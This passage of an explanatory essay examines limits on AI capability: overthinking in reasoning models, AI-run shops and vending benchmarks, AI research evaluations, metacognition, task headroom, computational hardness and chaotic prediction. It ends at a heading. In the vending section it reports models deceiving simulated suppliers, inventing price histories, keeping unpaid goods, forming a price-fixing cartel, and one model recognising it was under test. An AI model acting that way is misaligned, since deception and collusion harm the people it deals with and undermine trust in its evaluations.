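The experiment on being switched off comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about accuracy. Test-time compute is the computing a model does while it answers, rather than during training. Most of it goes into reasoning, which the model writes out in tokens, or pieces of words. The researchers looked for tasks on which more reasoning would do harm. In some runs they told the model how much to reason. In others they let it choose, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

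Their simplest task mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent of the time with long reasoning. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek R1 fell from about 70 percent in its shortest answers to 30 percent in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the distractions were snippets of computer code, o3 improved as the researchers told it to reason more, while Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80 percent.

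Familiar wording could also mislead the models. One question opened like the birthday paradox, a puzzle about how likely two people in a room are to share a birthday, but only asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the puzzle and tried to solve it instead of answering the question. Unlike people who fail the bat-and-ball problem because they stop thinking too soon, the models went wrong by continuing to reason when the first answer was right.

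A more realistic task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without examples, Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer, which made its predictions worse. Giving it examples of 8 or 16 real students with their grades largely fixed the problem.

The last accuracy task used logic puzzles, in which clues determine who sits where or has which job. When the models chose how long to reason, their longer answers were less accurate, and their written reasoning showed them testing many possibilities and doubting sound deductions. But hard-to-follow reasoning can itself make an answer long. When the researchers set the length, the results were mixed, and Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered.

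Gema and colleagues built most of these tasks to expose failures and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their results disprove the claim that more reasoning always helps, but provide little evidence of how often it hurts in ordinary use.

Studies suggest that more reasoning usually helps up to a point. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes accuracy that rises with the length of reasoning and then declines. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the open model R1-32B scored 41.4 percent on hard science questions with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 55.6 percent with 10,000, and 53.1 percent with 16,000. Accuracy rose by 14 points before it fell by 2.5, so a model with too little room to reason would do far worse than one with too much.

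Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how much accuracy models lose by reasoning past a correct answer. They made open models answer after each step of reasoning. If each model had stopped at its first correct answer, its accuracy on questions about images would have been nearly 10 percentage points higher on average. No real system could do this without already knowing the correct answer. The method can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that guessed afresh among four options at each of ten steps would pick the right one at least once 94 percent of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost correct answers more often on questions without listed options, where a lucky guess is less likely. Cutting the reasoning short, which a real system can do, saved computation but did not fix the problem.

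More capable models may need less reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which the best length of reasoning shrank as models became more capable. Habitually reasoning at length could therefore hurt a capable model more. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) found a possible example in Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. When it had to produce several lines of reasoning instead of one, its accuracy fell by 3.7 percent, and it failed 23 percent of the easy problems it had solved before. The set-up differed from Gema's, so this weakness is related but not the same. The newest models Gema tested were Opus 4 and o3, and none of these later experiments included the leading models of autumn 2026.

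### Running a shop

Unlike a wrong answer on a test, a bad business decision can make the next one harder. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop in this experiment, called Project Vend, was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy.

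Claudius lost money. It could write fluently about prices, but according to Anthropic, employees talked it into selling them goods well below cost, especially tungsten cubes. Anthropic also reported that Claudius at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, the companies used a newer model and added an AI chief executive, "Seymour Cash", which set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reported that direct discounts fell by about 80 percent, giveaways fell by half, and the shop began to make money. But it called the results mixed and saw deep flaws in how the agents worked on their own.

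We can't tell from the improvement how much better the newer model's judgement was, because the model arrived together with revised instructions, extra tools and new roles, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). A shopkeeper who has to justify discounts to a superior will probably give fewer of them, whether or not her judgement improves. But having a superior doesn't always prevent bad decisions. In December 2025 Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let one AI agent run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with another as its chief executive. The agent running the kiosk started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

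A simulation allows a fairer comparison between models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over several runs. Suppliers may cheat and deliveries may fail, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Because every model starts with the same money in the same market, the test comes close to measuring whether greater ability helps when other things are equal.

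In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. By late September, Andon Labs had published these results, some of them in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
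| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

The best score almost doubled in about seven months, so newer models do run this business better on the whole. But a newer model is not certain to earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5 and Opus 4.7. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 is about $1,950, which chance may explain, since the stated margin of error on Opus 5's average is about $2,100.

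Some failures became less of an obstacle. GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, trusted suppliers too readily. It once paid a supplier that had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Later OpenAI models are at the top of the table, so if they still have this weakness, it no longer prevents large profits.

A model can also be too suspicious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, described how Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a test of running a vending machine. The model recognised that it was being tested and even recalled details from a paper about the test. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and an exam question when customers complained. It was partly right, because the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden demands for refunds. But it bargained weakly and placed orders too small to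 get the wholesale discount. The report does not establish that suspicion caused the small orders. Still, Fable 5.2 knew more about its situation than a naive shopkeeper would, and it did not turn that knowledge into profit.

High scores can also come from conduct that would be unwise outside a simulation. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Opus 4.6 had earlier organised a price-fixing cartel. A simulated supplier cannot sue or warn others, so the final balance leaves out costs that a real business would face.

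Early results from real businesses are much less impressive. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems come up with their own business ideas and try to profit from them. Eight of the businesses on its page had made zero to four sales each and lost between $18 and $503. Many human start-ups also lose money at first, and the benchmark has no people running similar businesses for comparison. These figures therefore don't establish that AI systems choose worse than people, but they do show that a good year in the simulation doesn't guarantee success with real customers.

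### Open research questions

Computers can check some parts of research, such as whether a program runs, but they can't check a researcher's decisions about which experiment is worth doing and whether the result answers the question. Many tests of AI agents measure only the parts that computers can check. Another method is to send AI-written papers to reviewers who don't know who wrote them, but reviewers have too much to read and often disagree.

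In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran what they call "shadow evaluations". They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed all of the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, ended similarly. One plausible reason is that faulty code produces an error message within seconds, while an agent can pursue a poor idea for days before getting any sign that it won't work.

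Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. Someone who has spent months on a question may undervalue an approach unlike her own, though few people are better placed to see whether an answer is shallow. The study is good evidence that an AI system can be much better at engineering than at research judgement. We can't infer from it how long that gap will last, especially as OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

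### Knowing the limits of one's knowledge

Several of these failures involve poor judgment about when to stop or how far to trust a conclusion. Psychologists call the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking metacognition. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wise, and that it particularly lacks metacognition.

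Their argument begins with problems that analysis alone cannot solve, perhaps because the goals are unclear or the situation is new. People manage such problems with rules of thumb, such as copying someone who has succeeded before. But the rules often conflict, so people also need a way to choose among them. They have to recognise what they don't know, consider other people's views of the matter, and notice when a familiar method no longer fits. Johnson and his colleagues call these higher-level skills metacognition. They expect AI systems with better metacognition to cope better with new situations, and to be safer and easier for people to understand and work with.

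An ordinary test might miss this skill and give two systems the same score when one is much safer to rely on. Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each may pass 25 of its answers to a human for checking. One is good at identifying its likely errors and passes on 18 of its 20 errors, so 73 of the 75 answers it keeps are right, or 97 percent. The other picks answers at random and catches only about 5 errors, so about 80 percent of the answers it keeps are right.

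A defender of the link between ability and judgement can reply that training will teach metacognition like any other skill, and that more capable models should learn it better. Most exams encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, points from answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above 75 percent. A model trained under this rule would score higher by learning to estimate its own reliability.

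Some evidence supports the reply. When Hägele's team allowed models more reasoning, most became slightly less erratic. The team suggested that the models had got better at going back and correcting errors, a behavior that other researchers have seen emerge during training. If so, nobody had to build that form of self-monitoring separately. Wu's work also found that better models need less reasoning, which makes overthinking look like something developers could train away.

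But the scoring rule works only where someone can check the answers. Johnson and his colleagues are most concerned with problems whose answers can't be checked, where a developer has no obvious way to tell justified doubt from excessive caution. Hägele's team let the leading models state a probability for each option instead of committing to one, and their answers to the harder questions were still scattered. Caldarella and colleagues also found that models abandoned correct answers after training meant to improve their reasoning.

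The two sides disagree most about whether self-knowledge carries over from one field to another. A model might learn from a million exam questions when to leave an answer blank, and still misjudge whether a supplier's delivery is really on its way. GPT-5.1 accepted too much of what it was told, and Fable 5.2 seems to have accepted too little. If training on marked questions also corrected errors like these, metacognition would look like part of general ability. If it improved only exam answers, Johnson and his colleagues would have a strong case that metacognition is separate.

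## How much room for improvement a task leaves

Even an agent with perfect judgement can't get a better result than the task allows. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. A superintelligence would do about as well as a skilled person at a task with little headroom, but it could do far better at one with a lot, if it found out how.

Grace (2022) treats how much room for improvement tasks leave as an open question in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of weak points in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. She guesses that there is a lot, but that it varies by task. The best people can already solve a Rubik's cube about as reliably as any machine could. In other cases, people may already have most of the possible value. In Grace's example, if forks are 95 percent as good as they can be, the best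 designer imaginable could improve them by only about 5 percent. Other tasks are so complex or chaotic that further improvement soon becomes impossible.

Grace expects more room for improvement where people use clumsy methods. People can keep only a few digits in mind at once, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. As another example, she suspects that she uses her intuitions about water to think about the economy. She also expects more room for improvement in contests, and in jobs where thinking is the slow part and finishing in half the time is worth twice as much.

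### Three games

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball. Most children learn how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, which leaves no room for improvement against a careful opponent. Chess left plenty of room for improvement on human play, and the best machines have been stronger than the best people since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, because tiny differences in the ball's path grow too quickly.

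Planning in pinball leaves very little room for improvement, but a machine could still beat people at the game by reacting faster, or by aiming shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table.

The room for improvement also depends on which tools people may use. A chess player who can consult a chess program can copy its moves, which removes the gap between them. Grace argues that we should compare advanced AI with people who have the best available software, not with people working unaided. In her example, an AI artist might work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022 who used the image generators of the time.

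### What a skill gap buys

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which predict the average score between two players:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The formula gives these results:

| Rating advantage | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
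| 800 | 0.99 |

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern applied the formula to Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, and Komodo, a chess program rated 3358 in 2016. Komodo's advantage is 476 points, so its expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−476/400)), or 0.94. If it won 94 percent of games and lost the rest, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. A modest advantage on each move adds up to a large one over a game and makes winning a match nearly certain.

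This calculation is approximate, though nobody disputes that the best programs beat the best people. An expected score of 0.94 could also mean 88 wins and 12 draws in 100 games. Chess programs' ratings come mostly from games against one another, so they are only roughly comparable with Carlsen's. The calculation also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces.

In tic-tac-toe, two players who make no mistakes draw every game, so each averages a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a rating gap of zero in the Elo formula. If a superintelligence played only against a ten-year-old who knew how to force a draw, the two would end up with the same rating. The superintelligence's extra ability might let it set cleverer traps for a careless opponent, but it would not improve its results against a careful one.

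Chess, like tic-tac-toe, may have a limit on how well it can be played. Many experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. People are far from perfect play in chess, unlike in tic-tac-toe.

### Contests and other tasks

The prize in a contest depends on relative performance, so even a small advantage can win it. A horse that finishes a fraction of a second ahead wins the race. A small advantage can also matter in business, as Gwern notes of shipping companies, whose profit margins are often only a few percent. Suppose a delivery company takes in $100 million a year and spends $97 million. If better planning cuts its costs by 1 percent, its profit rises from $3 million to nearly $4 million.

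Many practical tasks have a point beyond which better performance hardly matters. For example, once a bridge can safely carry all its traffic, making it 1 percent stronger doesn't help drivers.

Contests can also limit how much greater ability achieves overall, because one side's gain is often another's loss. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with everything else as it was before. If every delivery company buys the same planning software, competition will probably force them to pass most of the savings on to customers. A machine could therefore be much better than people at winning contests without creating much that people value, though its ability to win is what matters for who would end up in control.

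### Problems that take too long to solve exactly

In some tasks the best answer is easy to describe but takes too long to find. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. With *n* cities, there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible routes, where *k*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Ten cities allow 181,440 routes. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about two years to check every route for 20 cities and nearly ten million years for 25.

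Better methods skip most of the routes. But every known method that always finds the shortest route has a worst-case running time that grows extremely fast as the number of cities increases.

Computer scientists call this problem NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way to solve it would also give a quick way to solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick general solution, but they haven't proved it. If they are right, even a superintelligence could not quickly solve every case with an ordinary step-by-step method, as *10 quick takes about AGI* explains.

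Simulating materials exactly takes a lot of computation for a similar reason. Engineers who design solar cells need to know a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have, because it affects which light the material absorbs. In principle, they could calculate it from Schrödinger's equation alone. But electrons repel one another, so the calculation can't treat them separately and has to assign a number to every possible combination of their positions.

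The number of combinations quickly becomes enormous. Suppose each electron can be at 10 points along each of three dimensions, or 1,000 positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Those electrons have 1,000^28, or 10^84, combinations of positions, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. A fast one, which treats the electrons around each point as if they were spread evenly, often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. Its computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, while that of a more accurate method, called GW, grows as the fourth power. If the fast method takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons they will take about two years and 19,000 years, respectively. Even GW can get the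 band gap of diamond wrong by about 8 percent.

Some writers use problems like these to argue that AI will face firm limits. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Keith Adams argues that fears about AI rest on intuitions about the undefined word "intelligence", and that computational difficulty is a more reliable guide to what AI can do. The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applied the idea of computational difficulty to AI systems that design their successors. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, doubling the designer's intelligence makes the mind it can build only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent. The new mind would be only 70 percent as intelligent as its designer.

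Gwern answers that the designer could copy itself to get a mind 100 percent as intelligent as itself. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but an AI might get more. Each further gain could take more resources than the last and still be worthwhile.

### Ways round the difficulty

Gwern's main reply is that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which people seldom need. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible, or less than 5 kilometres on a journey of 10,000. They knew this without finding the shortest route because they had proved a minimum length for any route.

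Particular cases can also be much easier than the worst ones. Researchers have found the shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities. Predicting how every possible protein will fold may be intractable, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which learned from measured protein shapes, predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well. Natural proteins are probably easier to predict than arbitrary ones because evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably.

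Sometimes people can change a problem instead of getting better at solving it. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so engineers put barcodes on the floor that it can scan to work out where it is. Even if a code were proven hard to break, spies could still steal the key or tamper with the computer before its owner receives it.

Chess and Go are also computationally hard, at least in versions with ever larger boards, yet machines far surpass people at both. The difficulty helps explain why there was room for improvement. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but they make mistakes at chess, so a machine that also plays imperfectly can beat them by making fewer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, makes a similar point that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity.

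But some problems have no good shortcuts. An anonymous commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who claims to study complexity theory, accepted Gwern's objections but replied that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. Predicting chaotic systems very accurately might be one. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* defended computational complexity as a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures how hard it is to approximate an answer in the average case. Neither comment is strong evidence by itself, but the second suggests a better test, which is how hard it is to get an answer good enough for the purpose rather than a perfect one.

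If ordinary computers can already find a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest, as in Gwern's best example, a superintelligence can't shorten it by more than that. A good approximation can get around a problem's difficulty, but it can also leave almost no room for improvement. Band gap estimates leave more room because their errors are larger.

### Whether intelligence itself has a ceiling

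François Chollet thinks intelligence itself has a limit, as particular tasks do. He called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, since improvements are marginal once the ball is nearly round. He thinks smart people have not quite reached the limit, but that machines' remaining advantages will mostly be things like speed and memory.

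Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from that experience. If two beginners end up playing a game equally well, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent in this sense.

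Efficiency in learning from data can have a limit because data contain only so much information. Suppose someone estimates the percentage of red balls in an urn by drawing 100 balls, returning each one before drawing the next. If the true figure is 60 percent, the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. A better mind can't do much about this unless it knows something else about the urn. It would need 400 draws to halve the typical error.

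Smith thinks Chollet may be right about some tasks. He says talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person if the topic were where to get lunch. He also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who believe few real-world tasks leave machines as much room to surpass people as chess did.

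The blogger Alex Towell disagrees, arguing in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that no method of learning is best for every problem, so a mind can be close to the limit only for some range of problems. Evolution fitted human minds to problems such as keeping track of a small group or planning a few steps ahead. Towell expects people to be much further from the limit on problems where hundreds of things affect one another at once. Chollet's own definition allows for this, because it measures intelligence over a chosen range of tasks.

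Chollet and Towell disagree more sharply about tools. Chollet says that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from computers and notes. Towell replies that someone who writes down 500 facts can still think about only a few of them together. His example is AlphaFold, which solved a problem biologists had worked on for decades. Smith similarly suspects that some laws of nature are too complicated for people to understand or explain to one another, but that an AI could use them.

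AlphaFold is good evidence that people had more room to improve at predicting protein shapes than their earlier results suggested. It is weaker evidence against Chollet, because people built AlphaFold and use it as a tool, so he could count its success as an example of what people can do with computers. That answer is less convincing if a machine does most of the work and the person only reads the result.

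Yudkowsky and Soares think that machines could far surpass human brains. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page from the online supplement to their book, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. At a billion switches a second, a transistor is ten million times as fast as a neuron. Even if doing the work of one neural signal took 1,000 switches in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do more than 27 years of human thinking in a day.

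They offer this to illustrate what physics allows, not to estimate how much computing it would take to simulate a brain. The calculation covers only speed, and they expect the quality of thought to improve too. Chollet could accept the calculation, since he also expects machines to be faster. But it makes his point about tools harder to defend, because a notebook or calculator doesn't let a person do 27 years of thinking in a day.

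### More computing and better results

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated how much "effective compute" could still grow. This is a measure of computing that also counts improvements in software: if a new program does the same job with half the computing, effective compute has doubled. They set aside regulation and other human obstacles, and estimated these limits:

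| Source of growth | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10^13 times |
| More efficient chips | about 10^6 times |
| More chips, using solar power on Earth | about 10^5 times |
| Capturing all the energy from the sun | a further 10^9 times |

Together, these make an increase of about 10^33 times.

The software estimate starts from the human brain, which they think does about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. They guessed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29. If the calculations are equally useful, software could become at least 10^5 times more efficient by matching the brain. They then multiplied this by between 10^4 and 10^12 to account for ways to learn better than people do, such as using better data and spending more time on focused study. The result is between 10^9 and 10^17, with a midpoint of 10^13 on a log scale.

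The estimate for chips has a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If each calculation takes about 10 erasures, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed that. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough note, and the software figure is especially uncertain, since the top of its range is 100 million times the bottom. Still, their estimates suggest that computing is far from its physical limits.

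But more computing doesn't necessarily produce much better results. If the computer that checked every route between 20 cities in two years were 10^33 times faster, it could check every route between only 42 cities in the same time. Researchers solved the problem for 85,900 cities by using better methods instead of checking every route. Simulating electrons exactly would gain even less from the faster computer. Each extra electron multiplies the work by at least 1,000, so the computer could add at most 11 electrons.

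With GW, the same increase in computing would let physicists simulate more than 100 million times as many electrons, and so larger pieces of material. But the predicted band gap would be no more accurate, because the errors from the approximation itself would remain.

More computing can still be very valuable even if it doesn't improve any single answer. As Smith points out, companies can run more copies of an AI by building more data centres, but they can't create more human workers that way. A thousand copies of a competent AI accountant could keep the books of a thousand firms, even if none was better than a good human accountant. More designers would not increase the 5 percent left to gain in fork design.

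Even when a task can be done better, the next improvement may require a large increase in ability. AI Impacts distinguishes the upper limit of a skill from how much the skill improves with each gain in intelligence. In a chaotic system, for example, finding the best rules of thumb may take great skill, but each further gain in intelligence may add less. For band gaps, nobody knows how accurate a computationally practical method could be or how much intelligence it would take to find one. A superintelligence might discover an approximation that physicists have missed, but we can't tell from the physical limits of computing whether one exists.

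## Prediction and its limits

To choose well, an agent has to estimate what will happen under each of its options. Some predictions fail because the calculation would take too long, as with the electrons in a solar cell. Others fail even though the calculation is easy, because nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. This happens in chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Beyond a certain time, called the prediction horizon, a forecast of such a system does no better than a simple baseline, such as the historical average.

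In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that knowledge of the present is always approximate. In a chaotic system, such knowledge soon becomes useless for predicting the future, however good the reasoning. They conclude that some abilities are tightly limited even for a mind with unlimited computing power.

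### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball. Three round discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with a gap *L* of 5 cm between any two. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces. The goal is to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

Two balls approach a disc of radius *R* in the same direction, on parallel paths a tiny distance *db* apart. The first ball's path, if extended, would miss the disc's centre by a distance *b*. The ball strikes the disc at an angle θ from the line joining the centre to the point of impact, so *b* = *R* sin θ. The second ball's angle differs by a small amount *dθ*, where *db* = *R* cos θ *dθ*.

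Each ball leaves the disc at the same angle at which it arrived, so a difference of *dθ* in where they strike becomes a difference of 2*dθ* in their directions afterwards. They then travel at least the distance *L* before they reach another disc, and drift apart all the way:

new gap ≥ 2*L* × *dθ* = (2*L*/*R*) × *db*/cos θ ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × *db*

The last step holds because cos θ is never greater than 1. With Heninger's numbers, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Two balls that start 0.1 mm apart will be at least 0.5 mm apart at the next disc and 2.5 mm apart at the one after.

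If the gap starts at 10^−10 m, about the width of an atom, twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if one ball hit a disc in the centre, the other would miss it. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the geometry is already simple. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might predict more bounces than people can, by designing better cameras or machining more precise discs, but argues that it could not get past about twelve.

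He bases that ceiling on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exactly its velocity can be. The ceiling is too low for something as heavy as a pinball, because for an 80-gram ball rolling at a metre a second, the principle alone would allow a precision of about 10^−17 m, ten million times finer than an atom. An atom's width is still a sensible practical limit, since the atoms in the ball and the discs are always jostling. Even a perfect machine limited only by the uncertainty principle could predict no more than about 22 bounces.

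### What better measurement buys

The ceiling moves so little because errors grow exponentially. If an error grows at a rate λ, then

prediction horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance ÷ initial error)

where the tolerance is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. In the pinball game λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. With a tolerance of 2 cm, the formula gives these horizons:

| Precision of the starting position | Longest possible horizon |
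|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 bounces |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 bounces |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom's width) | 11.9 bounces |

Each row assumes measurements a thousand times as precise as those in the row before. Achieving that improvement would be remarkable, but it would extend the prediction by only 4.3 bounces.

Heninger and Johnson point out that people can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion, such as how many balls out of a thousand will escape within ten bounces. In more complicated systems, the statistics may change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Even these systems can have patterns, and a superintelligence might find some that people have missed, but it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

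### Playing well without a long forecast

Heninger's pinball calculation applies to a ball that nobody touches after the launch. He writes that professional players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball with the flippers, then aiming for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them.

Heninger takes this as support for a ceiling on skill, since players can only do consistently well where they can predict the ball. But a player who can keep repeating a safe shot never needs to predict the ball twelve bounces ahead, so we can infer very little about the highest possible score from the limit on prediction. He concedes that playing this way results in "a pretty boring game", but that would not matter to an agent that cares only about points.

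An agent can also correct errors before they grow. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce and aim it to within 0.1 mm. For a nearly central hit, the error would be about 0.5 mm by the next disc. The machine would then measure the ball's position and nudge it again, so the error at each disc would stay near 0.5 mm, even over thousands of turns. Engineers control the unstable plasma in experimental fusion reactors in a similar way, with magnets that correct its position many times a second.

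Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because a tiny push at the start has a large effect later. But an agent that can push only once needs to know the system's starting state as precisely as a forecaster would. Otherwise the push will change where the system ends up, but the agent won't know where that is. Steering is much easier for an agent that can keep watching and pushing.

These replies refute the idea that unpredictability alone makes intelligence useless. They also show that an agent needs fast sensors and continued access to the thing it wants to control, as well as intelligence. A machine that operates the flippers can control a pinball far better than one that can only give advice before the ball is launched.

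### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The atmosphere is the best-studied chaotic system of practical importance. For decades, most meteorologists have believed that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

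In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason why the limit might be absolute. In the pinball formula, better measurement always adds some time, if only a little. But in the atmosphere small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error 1,000 km wide takes five days to ruin a forecast, an error 500 km wide takes 2.5 days to grow to 1,000 km, and each further halving of the width halves the time again. A forecaster who removes ever smaller errors gains 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days, which never adds up to more than ten. The horizon stays finite even as the initial error shrinks towards zero. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger limit.

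Lorenz's model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged, so researchers have tested the idea with detailed simulations. Zhang and colleagues used two global models, with grids as fine as 9 km and 3 km, in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019). They found that the current practical limit for forecasts in the middle latitudes is around ten days, and that reducing errors in the starting state tenfold would extend it by up to five days. Their results suggest that a limit would remain even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect measurements.

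Other simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite put the limit somewhat later, at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts can preserve some skill up to about 23 days, because random errors partly cancel out.

People can plan for weather they can't forecast. Suppose someone is organising an outdoor wedding six months ahead, and past records show a 30 percent chance of rain. A tent costs $2,000, and rain without a tent would cause $20,000 of damage. Going without a tent would cost $6,000 on average, so hiring one saves an average of $4,000. With a perfect forecast, the organiser would hire the tent only if it was going to rain, which would cost $600 on average and save another $1,400. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from a plan that works in any weather.

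### Thirty-day forecasts in hindsight

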